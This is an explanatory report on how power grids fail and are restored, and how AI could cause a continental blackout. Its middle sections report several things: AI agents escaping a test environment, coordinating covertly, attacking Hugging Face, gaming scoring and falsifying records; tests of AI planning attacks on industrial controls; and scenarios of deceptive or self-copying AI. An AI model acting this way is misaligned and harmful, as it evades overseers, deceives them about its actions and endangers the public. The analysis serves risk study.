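# Recovery prospects after an AI-caused collapse of power grids and supply chains

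## How a power grid works and what makes a blackout last

Electricity drives nearly everything else in a modern economy, including water pumps, refrigeration, fuel supply, telephones, payments and the computers that direct goods from factories to shops. If it failed across a continent, supply chains would fail soon after, and recovery would depend first on how quickly engineers could restore power. AI systems could cause such a failure by attacking a grid, by malfunctioning while helping to run one, or indirectly, if people shut down power and networks to stop them. No such collapse has happened, so any estimate of how one would unfold has to draw on past blackouts and on studies of solar storms, high-altitude nuclear explosions and cyberattacks.

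### From power station to customer

The generators in a power station produce electricity at a fairly low voltage. In North America the range is 10,000 to 25,000 volts, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official 2004 report on the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Ontario. A step-up transformer at the station raises the voltage to between 230,000 and 765,000 volts so that the transmission lines lose less energy as heat. The power a line carries is its voltage times its current, while the heat it wastes grows with the square of the current. For the same power, raising the voltage tenfold therefore cuts the current to a tenth and the wasted heat to a hundredth.

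Near a city, transformers in substations bring the voltage back down, and distribution lines carry the power to homes, which in North America use it at 120 and 240 volts. Some factories connect at higher voltages, from 12,000 to 115,000 volts. Grids mostly carry alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, because transformers can change its voltage easily and cheaply. A grid cannot move much power over long distances without large power transformers, which are those rated at 100 megavolt-amperes or more.

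The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) notes that most outages American customers notice begin in the distribution lines, where a tree falls on a wire or a car hits a pole. A region-wide blackout requires a failure in the high-voltage network. North America has three such networks, called interconnections, which cover the east, the west and most of Texas. Only a few small direct-current links join them, and the 2003 blackout, which began in Ohio, stayed within the eastern one.

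### How one fault becomes a wide blackout

A grid stores little electricity, so power stations have to produce it at the moment customers use it. The large rotating generators in an interconnected grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, which is 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers draw more power than the stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency drops, and it rises when customers draw less. Operators and automatic controllers keep adjusting output to hold the frequency steady, because a large deviation makes turbine blades vibrate and can damage them. If the frequency falls very low, automatic devices disconnect blocks of customers to protect the rest of the system, a step called load shedding.

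Operators have much less control over the route the power takes. It divides among all the available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, which is their opposition to alternating current. When one line goes out of service, its load moves at once to the others, which heat up, stretch and sag towards whatever is underneath them. Operators therefore leave enough margin for the grid to keep working after losing any one important line or generator (the "N-1 criterion"). Losing several in quick succession can exceed that margin.

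From there the protective relays do the spreading. A relay is a device that monitors a line and opens its circuit breakers when the readings indicate a short circuit. The commonest type works out the line's apparent impedance from the voltage V and the current I:

Z = V / I

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the impedance Z, which is the ratio of voltage to current (V/I), falls. When it falls far enough, the relay trips the line, sometimes in less than a tenth of a second. Each relay has three settings. The first covers the nearest 80 percent of the line and trips without delay. The second reaches slightly past the far end and trips after a short wait. The third, "zone 3", extends well beyond the line and trips after a longer wait, as a backup for relays elsewhere. But a badly overloaded line with sagging voltage also has a low V/I, and the relay has no other measurement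 to distinguish an overload from a distant short circuit.

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, power lines in northeast Ohio failed over the course of an hour, some after touching trees that the utility had not kept trimmed. Then, at 16:05:57, a zone 3 relay, working as designed, tripped Sammis-Star, a 345,000-volt line that had no fault. Its power shifted to other lines and overloaded them, and their relays tripped in turn. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down by 16:13, and tens of millions of people had no electricity. Most of those losses came within about three minutes, too fast for control room operators to intervene.

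The cascade stopped partly because the disturbance weakened with distance, and partly because the denser high-voltage networks to the south and west could absorb the surges. The Northeast broke away as an electrical island with more demand than generation, then split into smaller islands. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces kept their power because they were in islands where generation matched demand or fast load shedding made up the difference.

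The relays that spread a blackout also tend to keep it short, because they disconnect generators and transformers before a surge can wreck them. As a result, cascading blackouts seldom do serious physical damage beyond the failure that started them, according to *The Many Causes of Grid Failure*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2017 study. The number of people who lose power is therefore a poor guide to how long the blackout will last.

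### Control systems and the ring of dependence

Operators run the grid through computer systems usually known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Sensors along the lines and in the substations send measurements to a control centre, where software assembles them into a picture of the whole network. The control centre sends commands back, for instance to open a breaker. Large power stations have their own control computers, and utilities use timing signals from GPS satellites to synchronise equipment over long distances. In 2003, two computer errors left operators without an accurate picture of their own grid, which is a large part of why a line touching a tree grew into the biggest blackout the United States had seen.

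After the power goes out, the same computers can also quickly show engineers what has broken. Without them, utilities send crews and aircraft to look for the damage.

The grid's control systems need communications networks, some owned by the utility and others leased from outside companies, and those networks need electricity. Gas-fired power stations depend on pumping stations to maintain pipeline pressure, which is why the National Academies list those pumping stations among the first customers to reconnect after a blackout. Waterworks need power to pump and treat water, and many power stations need water for cooling. Because the grid, fuel, telecommunications and water systems depend on one another, a failure in one can disrupt the others, which can then disrupt the first system further.

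Backup supplies let services run without the grid for a while. British hospitals, for example, must keep generators and 11 days' worth of diesel. But Alexander and Pescaroli (2019) report in *What are cascading disasters?* that few of those generators are adequately tested and many are in poor repair. Some services have also become more fragile. Telephones used to draw their power from the same wires that carried the voice, according to the National Academies' *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012). The spread of computers has also left some providers of water, food, fuel and communications more exposed to power cuts.

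This mutual dependence matters more the longer repairs take. Engineers have working telephones and fuelled trucks until batteries and fuel tanks run out. After that, they have to repair the grid while the services they rely on are failing too.

### Three kinds of damage

How long a blackout lasts depends mostly on what has broken, and for the purposes of recovery the possibilities come down to three.

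The mildest case is a shutdown in which the grid has switched itself off, or people have switched it off, but its machines and controls still work. Restoration then takes hours to days. Engineers can usually bring in power from a neighbouring region that still has it. Where they cannot, they use a black start, which means restarting selected power stations without outside supply. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, Spain's grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) had restored 99.95% of demand by 7 a.m. the next day.

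When a grid loses its control systems, the lines and transformers are undamaged, but the computers that monitor and control them are blank or locked, or operators no longer trust what they display. Restoring power then takes days to months. Part of the supply may return early, because crews can work some switches by hand and protective relays still give some protection against mistakes. The rest has to wait while specialists find out which devices are compromised and rebuild them. Outside experts are of limited use, since one utility's control system may have little in common with another's. The upper end of the range is a judgement, as the National Academies call the restoration time after a cyberattack unclear, and in 2017 they had no large American case to measure it by.

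Loss of equipment means the destruction of machines that are slow to replace, not the lines and poles that utilities routinely rebuild after storms. Large power transformers are the main concern because they are expensive, hard to move and often custom-built for one site. Replacing them "could take months or years", according to the 2012 study. In the meantime, operators can reroute some power and ration what is left, so the blackout need not be total. According to the same study, a well-planned attack on key substations would deny large regions bulk power for weeks or months, with rolling blackouts until the repairs were complete. How much rationing can help depends on how many transformers survive.

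Real events can combine the three. If a transformer has burned out and the control computers are also down, repairs take longer because crews first have to find the damage on foot. A cyberattack on the controls can also mean replacing equipment. If the malicious code in a hacked relay is in the software that the manufacturer installed, the utility may have to replace the relay or return it to the manufacturer.

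Research on long blackouts focuses mainly on three threats. One is a geomagnetic storm, a disturbance of Earth's magnetic field by the sun that drives unwanted currents through long power lines. Researchers worry about losing large transformers, which these currents can overheat. However, the storm of March 1989 left six million people in Québec without power for only about nine hours.

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, or HEMP, is the burst of electric and magnetic fields from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. Its first, extremely fast part could damage the electronics in control systems and its slow final part could damage transformers, so a grid could lose both at once.

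A cyberattack uses malicious software or stolen access to disrupt the computers that run a grid. The usual fear is that operators would lose their control systems, though a sophisticated attacker could also damage machinery.

Only the last of these is an obvious route for an AI system, but most research on losing many transformers at once is about storms and pulses. The estimates differ widely. *An assessment of threats to the American power grid (2019)*, a review article, describes three studies of how the slow part of a pulse would affect the American grid. One predicted little damage, another the collapse of the entire grid, and the third the loss of a few scattered transformers.

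### Restoration, recovery and the limits of the evidence

Restoration means getting electricity flowing to customers again. Recovery, though engineers often use the word to mean the same thing, is the return of a society's population, industry and institutions to working order, and it takes longer. The National Academies note that after a destructive hurricane, a utility can finish its repairs and still sell less power than before, because some of the homes and businesses it supplied no longer exist. Rebuilding can take years. A cascading failure or a cyberattack leaves buildings standing, so recovery follows almost at once if the outage is short. After months without power, a quick recovery would be much less certain, since firms could have closed and people could have moved away or died in the meantime.

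No modern continent has lost its electricity for months, so what researchers know about outages that long comes from models and smaller events. Alexander and Pescaroli estimate that wide-area blackouts happen about once a year worldwide and usually take days or weeks to fix. Definitions of long outages reflect this experience. The National Academies call an outage long if it lasts several days or more, and the NGA, the association of US state governors, calls one extreme if it lasts several weeks and involves severe physical damage.

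Extrapolating from small outages to large ones has already failed once, in predicting how often they happen. The National Academies' study plotted 1,002 outages on the American high-voltage system between 1984 and 2015. A curve that fitted the outages below 500 megawatts of lost demand predicted far fewer large blackouts than occurred.

Restoration times from smaller blackouts probably understate how long a continent-wide blackout would last. In nearly every past blackout, utilities could draw power from a working grid next door, and after major storms they have brought in crews and equipment from thousands of miles away. A continent-wide blackout would remove most of that help. Utilities have plans for restarting without a neighbour's power, but they cannot rehearse them in full because that would mean switching off the grid.

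## How AI could bring down power grids and supply chains

As of December 2026, nobody has reported a regional blackout caused by AI. Such a blackout could happen in four ways. People could use AI to attack utilities. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could do the same without anyone telling them to. Many automated systems could fail together. Or people could cut the power themselves to stop an AI.

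The evidence is strongest for attacks by people, which would most likely disable a region's control systems. A fault in widely used software, or a decision to switch everything off, could more easily affect several continents on the same day but would probably leave power stations and transformers undamaged. None of the four causes would easily destroy large transformers on several continents at once, which would be the hardest damage to repair.

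### People using AI to attack utilities

In the summer of 2026, hackers attacked a series of water systems in the United States. Around the same time, a British power plant shut down for four days after a break-in that The Telegraph attributed to hackers backed by Iran. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that US officials had warned of hackers using an AI-generated script against a device common in critical infrastructure. The same device had played a key role in the water system attacks.

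The effects were small. Water pressure changed in some towns, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. The loss of the British plant did not affect the country's wider power supply. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, a security firm, had medium confidence that the same group was behind the attacks in both countries.

The specialists Sabin interviewed say AI saves hackers time and study but doesn't give them a fundamentally new way into industrial equipment. An attacker might once have had to obtain a specialised controller, or read its manuals, before targeting it.

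Some governments already had the skill to attack industrial systems. Dragos' *Frontier AI in OT Defense* (2026), a webinar from a company that protects such systems, says that for decades intruders mostly spied. The first reusable toolkit for attacking industrial controls appeared in 2021, militaries became involved soon afterwards, and by 2024 states were arming groups outside their own forces. The webinar also describes an AI-assisted break-in at a Mexican water utility. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced AI agents in cyber operations.

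Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested how well ten AI models could plan an attack on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Each model received information about a target and had to plan the steps to a set objective. The company ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, as Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*. Three of the ten models succeeded in about 90 percent of their attempts. Three others, which the researchers placed at the frontier of capability, succeeded in between 17.9 and 31.9 percent. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one succeeded 36.2 percent of the time and the best American one 5.2 percent. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those with low scores lacked skill or refused because of safeguards.

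Nobody carried out these plans, and the models did not have to do all the work of gathering information about a target. But Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas said that the software guiding the models through the task was fairly simple and that a better version could have improved their results. The scores of the open-weight models are worth tracking because a company can monitor the users of a model it hosts and cut them off, but it cannot do this when people run the model themselves.

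Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, tested AI models on eight attack scenarios in its isolated laboratory. The models met every objective and moved physical equipment within minutes, according to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026). Starting from a foothold at the edge of a network, they reached the part that controls industrial equipment in just over 16 minutes.

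The UK government's AI Security Institute built two simulated networks to test how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. One requires a 32-step attack on a company's computers, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 performed on them. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use during its attempt improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no levelling off. An attacker with more money can therefore get more out of the same model. It is still unknown how often such attacks would work against a real utility.

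An AI attack on a power grid would go through the computers that control it, as the attacks on Ukraine's grid did, so the most likely damage is a loss of control systems. Wrecking many large transformers would be harder because the attacker would also have to overcome the protection at each site. William Banks, a law professor at Syracuse University, says in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) that a successful breach of part of the grid would leave customers without power for days or weeks.

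A cascade could carry the blackout well beyond the utilities that the hackers entered. It is harder to judge how many utilities they could enter at once. Differences between utilities' control systems have helped to limit the number, because attackers have had to learn each system separately, but AI makes that learning easier. Emerson Brooking, an expert on international security, told Skinner that attackers could now exploit flaws in potentially hundreds of targets at once. Many industrial devices are also still easy to reach. *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, 2026) reports that published warnings and hacking campaigns have made little difference to the amount of important infrastructure exposed on the internet.

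Attackers usually have a particular enemy, which tends to keep the damage on one continent, but a war between alliances could spread it to more than one. If Mueller is right about the summer's attacks, one group has already disrupted utilities in North America and Europe at about the same time, though on a tiny scale.

### AI agents acting without authorization

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being told to. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full capability. The agents escaped their test environment and reached the internet. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep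 apart found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They divided up the work, tried to manipulate the test's scoring and falsified some records of their actions.

Earlier, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had left about 18,000 posts on a German programmers' wiki, where they traded answers and ways around their restrictions. In May, OpenAI agents had also targeted RubyGems, a widely used software package repository, and researchers linked them to hundreds of malicious packages there.

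None of these incidents was an attack on a power company, so they are only indirect evidence about the risk to grids. They show that agents will sometimes attack systems unrelated to their assignment, and a utility could become a target in the same way. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, and Sabin notes that even an unsuccessful attack can disrupt essential operations.

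The most likely damage would again be a loss of control systems, partly because engineers would stop trusting them. If agents had altered some of the records, as they did in July, staff could not be sure which computers were still safe to use and would have to check or rebuild them. An accident of this kind would probably affect one utility or a few. But agents on the internet can reach any country and, unlike a government at war, would have no allies to avoid harming. A large group of them could enter utilities on several continents at once.

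### The dispute over swarms and blackouts

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepted that the Hugging Face break-in had hurt nobody and done minimal economic damage, but he worried about a swarm of agents with greater abilities and equally bad aims. He wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), such a swarm might gain control of the whole internet through a lasting botnet, which is a network of hijacked computers, and that the damage might run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The forecast does not mention power grids.

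Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, predicted a disaster comparable to Chernobyl by the end of 2027 in an interview with The Guardian, according to *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style “Blackout” Caused by AI* (Landymore, 2026). He imagined an AI-powered attack on an energy system that caused a massive brownout (a severe drop in the power supply) and took down power grids or the world's financial system for an extended period. He also thought that "we could recover from it", and that the shock would make world leaders pay attention.

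Many security specialists reject Amodei's forecast. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called it "not a credible warning". He objected that Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break into so many computers, how the botnet would persist or how it would escape law enforcement (Johnson, 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*). Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify said a single takeover is nearly impossible because the internet consists of many separate networks and technologies (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, added that AI agents need a lot of computing power. If they use a company's model, the company can cut them off, and if they use an open one, somebody has to pay for the computers.

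That is a real constraint, but it did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while the agents were taking part in OpenAI's own tests. A blackout also doesn't require control of the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. Still, a network of hijacked computers would not by itself give anyone control of substations, so Amodei's forecast is weak evidence about power cuts, even if it is right about the internet.

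Robert M. Lee, the head of Dragos (not the Lee at the SANS Institute), is more concerned with current attackers. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), he writes that adversaries are already operating inside industrial systems, and that companies are adding AI to those systems faster than they are learning to monitor them. On this view, talk of worst cases can distract from the states and criminals that already use AI.

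Lawson (2026) is harsher in *The Day After 2*. AI companies have begun rehearsing for the aftermath of a major attack that might even shut off power and water, and Lawson compares this to a script that people in cybersecurity policy have followed for thirty years. The script treats catastrophe as inevitable and serious people's worry as evidence of the threat. Thirty years of similar warnings are a good reason to distrust forecasts that give dates, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because for most of that time no AI model could have carried out the attacks in Booz Allen's laboratory.

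### Many automated systems failing together

A collapse could also happen without an attack on the grid. In the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "correlated automation failure". In his scenario, society has handed much of its daily running to AI systems, some of which acquired a drive for influence during training and behave well only as long as that serves them. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then pushes a few systems into conditions unlike those of their training, and they go wrong. Their failures make the disturbance worse, which pushes more systems into unfamiliar conditions, until people cannot recover control.

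The process resembles a cascade on a grid, and it could happen even if the AI has no hidden drives. Products built on the same AI model are likely to make the same mistake in the same unfamiliar situation. Such a shared fault defeats the N-1 criterion, because a backup running the same software can fail along with the main system.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks, though the power stayed on. Skinner describes more than a week of outages in the United States in November 2026. A Microsoft failure lasted a day and affected millions of users, the aviation authority halted flights nationwide for hours, and bank outages disrupted transactions. Officials found no evidence that the November incidents were connected or malicious, and they traced the halt in flights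 to problems during an upgrade of old equipment. There is no sign that AI caused any of the 2024 or 2026 outages. They are relevant here only because they show how many services can stop when a few large systems fail.

A shared software fault would most likely shut down a grid but leave its equipment intact, because protective relays would still disconnect machines before they were damaged. Supply chains are probably more exposed to such a fault than grids are. A warehouse, a shipping line and a bank on three continents may all depend on the same cloud company, while each utility's control system is somewhat different. This gap in exposure will shrink if many utilities use the same few AI models to run their grids.

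The severity of the failure would depend on whether people could manage without the automation. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. Many software faults take less time than that to fix, but a longer one could leave an undamaged power station or waterworks idle because too few of its staff knew how to run it by hand.

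### Cutting the power to stop an AI

A government might also black out a region on purpose if an AI were copying itself from computer to computer and nobody could remove it. Whether that would make sense depends on where the AI could run, which specialists disagree about. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, told CBS News that people could not unplug a leading model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, points out that such models need what are in effect supercomputers, almost all of which are in data centres. Johnson quotes Tait as saying there is zero chance of Anthropic's most capable models escaping to run elsewhere.

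If Tait is right, the owners of a few data centres could switch them off, and nobody would need to black out a continent. His argument is weaker for smaller models, which run on cheaper machines, and for a stolen copy of a large model, which might run in another company's data centre.

But even if Coxon is right, cutting off the public grid would be a clumsy way to stop an AI. Data centres generally have backup generators, so homes would go dark while the computers kept running. Disconnecting communications networks would be more direct, but it would also halt many payments and deliveries and hamper grid operators, who need communications to keep the power on.

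A blackout that grew out of many hurried precautions seems more plausible than one a government planned. Brooking told Skinner that recovery from a major cyberattack would be slow or impossible, which would lead responders to take more systems offline as a precaution. He added that every attempt to fix a flaw risks knocking out other systems that depend on the one under repair. So the disruption could spread even if each decision was sensible on its own.

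An orderly shutdown would do little damage to equipment. Operators could choose the sequence, have crews and fuel ready, and keep some power stations running to restart the rest. But if governments agreed to act together, a shutdown could also cover several continents more easily than any other kind of collapse, and engineers would then have no working neighbouring grid to draw power from.

Somebody would then have to decide when it was safe to switch the grid back on. Unless someone could show that the AI was gone from the control computers, engineers would have to check them slowly, as they would after a cyberattack, even though every machine still worked. A government that tried to destroy the AI's hardware with a high-altitude nuclear explosion could also damage the grid's equipment.

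### An AI's own need for electricity

Some people doubt that an AI would ever destroy a power grid, because AI runs on electricity. The argument holds for an AI that plans ahead, needs to keep running to reach its goals and depends on the public supply. For now, such an AI would also need people to fuel the power stations, repair the lines and make the chips. It would have good reason not to wreck the large transformers of several continents, but less reason to avoid a short or distant blackout. An AI running in Virginia would lose little from a blackout in Spain, and backup generators could keep its data centre running through a brief outage at home.

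An AI's need for electricity may deter it from causing a blackout deliberately, but it doesn't prevent accidents. An agent could crash a controller while looking for something else, or a thousand copies of a program could all misread the same unusual measurement, without any decision to cause a blackout.

When people misuse AI, the attacker's interests are what matter. A hostile government keeps its own electricity when an enemy's grid fails, and it can run the AI model on its own territory. If the model runs in the victim's country, the attacker may not care whether the blackout shuts the model down.

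An AI acting on its own might not protect itself either. According to Franzen, METR found that some of the Hugging Face agents ran experiments that put their own test results at risk because the findings might help the group. A bad test result is a much smaller loss than a power cut, but if agents will accept losses for a group, a swarm spread over many data centres might tolerate a blackout that shut down some of its members.

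The argument also weakens if the AI has its own electricity. Some data centres have gas-fired generators on site, but the pipelines that feed them may rely on pumping stations that need the grid. Solar panels with batteries, or a nuclear reactor with fuel already loaded, would last longer. An AI with such a supply could lose less from a blackout than the people trying to stop it, and could gain from one if it then obstructed repairs. It would still eventually run short of spare parts, unless it also controlled the factories that make them and the mines and transport that supply those factories.

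## Restarting a grid whose equipment survived

After a shared software fault or a deliberate shutdown, engineers would probably have little to repair, but most large power stations need electricity to start. A coal or gas station has to run pumps, fans and control computers before it produces anything, and it normally takes that power from the grid. Past restarts have taken from half a day to about a week.

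Even routine storm damage can take longer than that to repair. Hurricane Ida put more than 200 American transmission lines out of service in 2021. Utilities ended half of the transmission outages within 4.2 days but needed 19.1 days to end 95 percent of them (Ekisheva, Pratt and colleagues, 2023, *Grid Restoration After Extreme Weather Events*).

### From a dead grid to a working one

Operators begin by opening circuit breakers to split the dead network into pieces. If they left it whole, the first generator to start would face the demand of every customer at once and would trip. In Spain, the grid operator does this while asking certain hydroelectric stations to start, according to *Zero power on the grid. Now what?* by the Spanish utility Endesa.

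Hydroelectric stations are well suited to restarting a grid because they need little power to start. A battery or a small diesel generator supplies enough to open the water gates and magnetise the station's main generator, and the falling water then turns the turbine. Some gas turbines can also start without grid power, using a diesel engine or a battery to spin them up.

The operators then send power along a route of lines and substations to a larger station that cannot start by itself. Restoration plans name this route in advance, which can be a weakness if one of its lines is unusable. The National Academies explain that if no neighbouring grid can help, nuclear plants have priority because they need power for a safe shutdown. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops, so the cooling pumps must keep running, powered by emergency diesel generators until outside power arrives.

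Each running station becomes the centre of an electrical island, where operators connect customers block by block and raise the station's output to match. Once two islands are steady, operators can join them by closing a breaker, but first they have to match the voltage and frequency on both sides and wait until the two alternating currents rise and fall together. Otherwise a surge would flow between the islands and could trip both or damage a generator's shaft.

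Larger islands are easier to run because any one block of customers is a smaller share of the total. Britain's National Energy System Operator plans to build regional islands and join them into larger ones, working towards a single national grid (*Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*). Hospitals and other critical customers get priority, and some others may have to wait until more power stations are running.

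### A worked example

Suppose a 50-megawatt hydroelectric unit has to restart a 500-megawatt gas-fired steam station 60 kilometres away, on a grid that normally runs at 50 hertz (cycles per second). The figures are illustrative but realistic.

When operators connect a block of customers, the generator slows and the frequency begins to fall at this rate:

df/dt = (f × P) / (2 × H × S)

Here f is the normal frequency, P is the size of the new block and S is the capacity of the running generators. H, assumed here to be 4, is the number of seconds the energy stored in their rotation could supply their full output.

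If the block is 2.5 megawatts and only the hydro unit is running, the frequency starts to fall by about 0.3 hertz per second. The unit can correct that by letting in more water, which takes a few seconds. A 25-megawatt block would make the frequency fall by 3.1 hertz per second. For comparison, the rate in Portugal exceeded 1.5 hertz per second as its grid collapsed in April 2025, according to INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*, from a Portuguese research institute. So the restart has to begin with small blocks:

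1. The hydro unit starts, and operators connect a nearby town in four blocks of 2.5 megawatts. The load is now 10 megawatts.
2. They energize the line to the large station. A long line with little load raises the voltage, because it produces reactive power, the part of an alternating flow that swings back and forth without doing any work. At 220,000 volts this line would produce about 8 megavolt-amperes of it, which the hydro unit can absorb. A 400,000-volt line of the same length would produce about 35, which could be too much for such a small unit.
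3. The large station starts its pumps and fans one motor at a time. They need 25 megawatts, which brings the load to 35 and leaves the hydro unit 15 to spare.
4. About three hours later, the large station's generator is up to speed and operators synchronize it with the hydro unit. The island now has 550 megawatts of capacity. A 25-megawatt block lowers the frequency by less than 0.3 hertz per second, slightly less than the first small block did.
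5. Operators connect 25 megawatts every ten minutes. Going from 35 to 500 megawatts, with 50 held in reserve, takes 19 blocks and a little over three hours. At twenty minutes per block it would take more than six.

Operators have to connect customers to a large steam station soon after it starts, because it cannot run steadily at very low output. This leaves little time between the last two steps.

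Portugal's restart in 2025 followed a similar pattern. Its grid operator restarted the Castelo de Bode hydroelectric station and the gas-fired Tapada do Outeiro station, then reconnected customers near them, according to REN's *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025). INESC TEC says the operator reconnected them in steps of about 5 megawatts at first, then 10 and later 30.

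### Why a restart can collapse

A block of customers often draws more power when it comes back than it did before the blackout, which engineers call cold load pickup. For example, if 1,000 homes have 3-kilowatt electric heaters that each run a third of the time, at random times, the homes draw about 1 megawatt together on an ordinary day. After a night without power, every home is cold and every thermostat switches its heater on, so the same homes draw 3 megawatts. The excess lasts until the homes are warm again. Refrigerators, water heaters and air conditioners behave similarly, and electric motors briefly draw several times their normal current as they start.

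Rooftop solar panels make total demand harder to predict. They disconnect when the grid fails, so when power returns, the homes that have them draw all their electricity from the grid. A few minutes later the panels may switch back on, reducing the demand that operators have just balanced.

Forecasts can also overestimate demand after a national blackout. NESO expects that much of the demand in its forecasts may never materialise, and it calls the problem under-researched. A district of closed factories may draw almost no power, while a district of cold homes may draw two or three times its usual load.

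If a block is too large, the frequency drops until relays disconnect customers or the generator trips. If demand suddenly falls, the generator speeds up and the voltage rises, which can also trip it. Either event can shut down a small island completely, and the operators then have to start again. NESO's computer model of a restart assumes that one attempt in 20 to connect a block will fail.

### Three restorations compared

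Restorations of grids that were largely intact have varied widely in length, and the size of the blackout explains little of the difference.

| Blackout | Cause | Extent | Time to full supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeastern US and Ontario, 14 August 2003 | Lines touching trees, computer faults, then a cascade of relay trips | About 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts | Up to four days in parts of the US; rationing in Ontario for more than a week |
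| Venezuela, 7 March 2019 | Loss of the lines from the Guri dam; origin disputed | Most of the country, about 30 million people | About a week |
| Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025 | Rising voltage and a cascade of generator disconnections | More than 50 million people and about 31,500 megawatts | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 to 18 in Spain |

When American and Canadian operators restarted their grids after the 2003 blackout, neighbouring grids on several sides still had power. So did an area within the blackout, mostly in western New York, where customers were using about 5,700 megawatts. Operators restored much of New York and Ontario by working outwards from that area. New York City had its power back after about 29 hours. Ontario took longer, partly because of its nuclear stations. A reactor that shuts down abruptly builds up xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, and reactors of the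 Canadian design may then be unable to restart for a day or two.

Venezuela had far fewer resources for a restart. The Guri dam supplied about four-fifths of its electricity over very long lines. The government blamed the blackout on sabotage and a cyberattack on the dam's controls, while many independent engineers thought a brush fire had burned under badly maintained lines. Fuel-burning stations that could have supported a restart lacked fuel or were out of order, many experienced engineers had emigrated, and neighbouring countries could send little power. Operators brought back part of the grid but lost it again on 9 March 2019, and more large blackouts followed later that month. The equipment was intact enough to restart, but years of neglect had left the grid without the spare capacity a restart needs.

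The blackout in Spain and Portugal was a new kind for Europe, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. As voltage rose in southern Spain, generators disconnected to prevent damage. They had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised it further and triggered more disconnections. Automatic load shedding could not stop the cascade, and the grid collapsed in about 90 seconds.

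Power from France reached the Hernani substation in northern Spain at 12:43 p.m., ten minutes after the collapse, Red Eléctrica reports. Spain relied first on its links with France and Morocco and later added black starts, while Portugal began with black starts and later used its links with Spain, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). The first Portuguese station started at 4:11 p.m. Spanish time, more than three and a half hours after the collapse, according to the encyclopedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*.

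Much of the black start failed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the final report, lists failed attempts in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia. Operators had to energise them all from neighbouring areas. Some stations were hard to start, and solar and wind generators that operators could not control upset the balance of the electrical islands.

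Power returned to customers slowly even where the network was live. By 10 p.m. Spain had energized 62 percent of its substations but restored only 43.3 percent of demand, according to INESC TEC. It finished restoring the transmission network at about 4 a.m. The Expert Panel recommended realistic tests of black starts and island operation every three years, joint training for the companies involved, and rules on when solar generators may reconnect.

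### Batteries and the time limit

Every substation has a bank of batteries, which the grid normally keeps charged. They power the mechanisms that open and close the circuit breakers, the protective relays, and the link to the control centre. Utilities commonly size them to last about eight hours, and some important sites have batteries that last a day or more.

Once a substation's batteries are flat, operators can no longer monitor it or switch it remotely, and its lines have no protection against short circuits. A crew has to bring a portable generator before the site can safely rejoin the grid. A regional blackout might require visits to a few dozen sites, but after a continental one, thousands of substations would lose battery power within hours of each other, and there would not be enough crews or generators for all of them.

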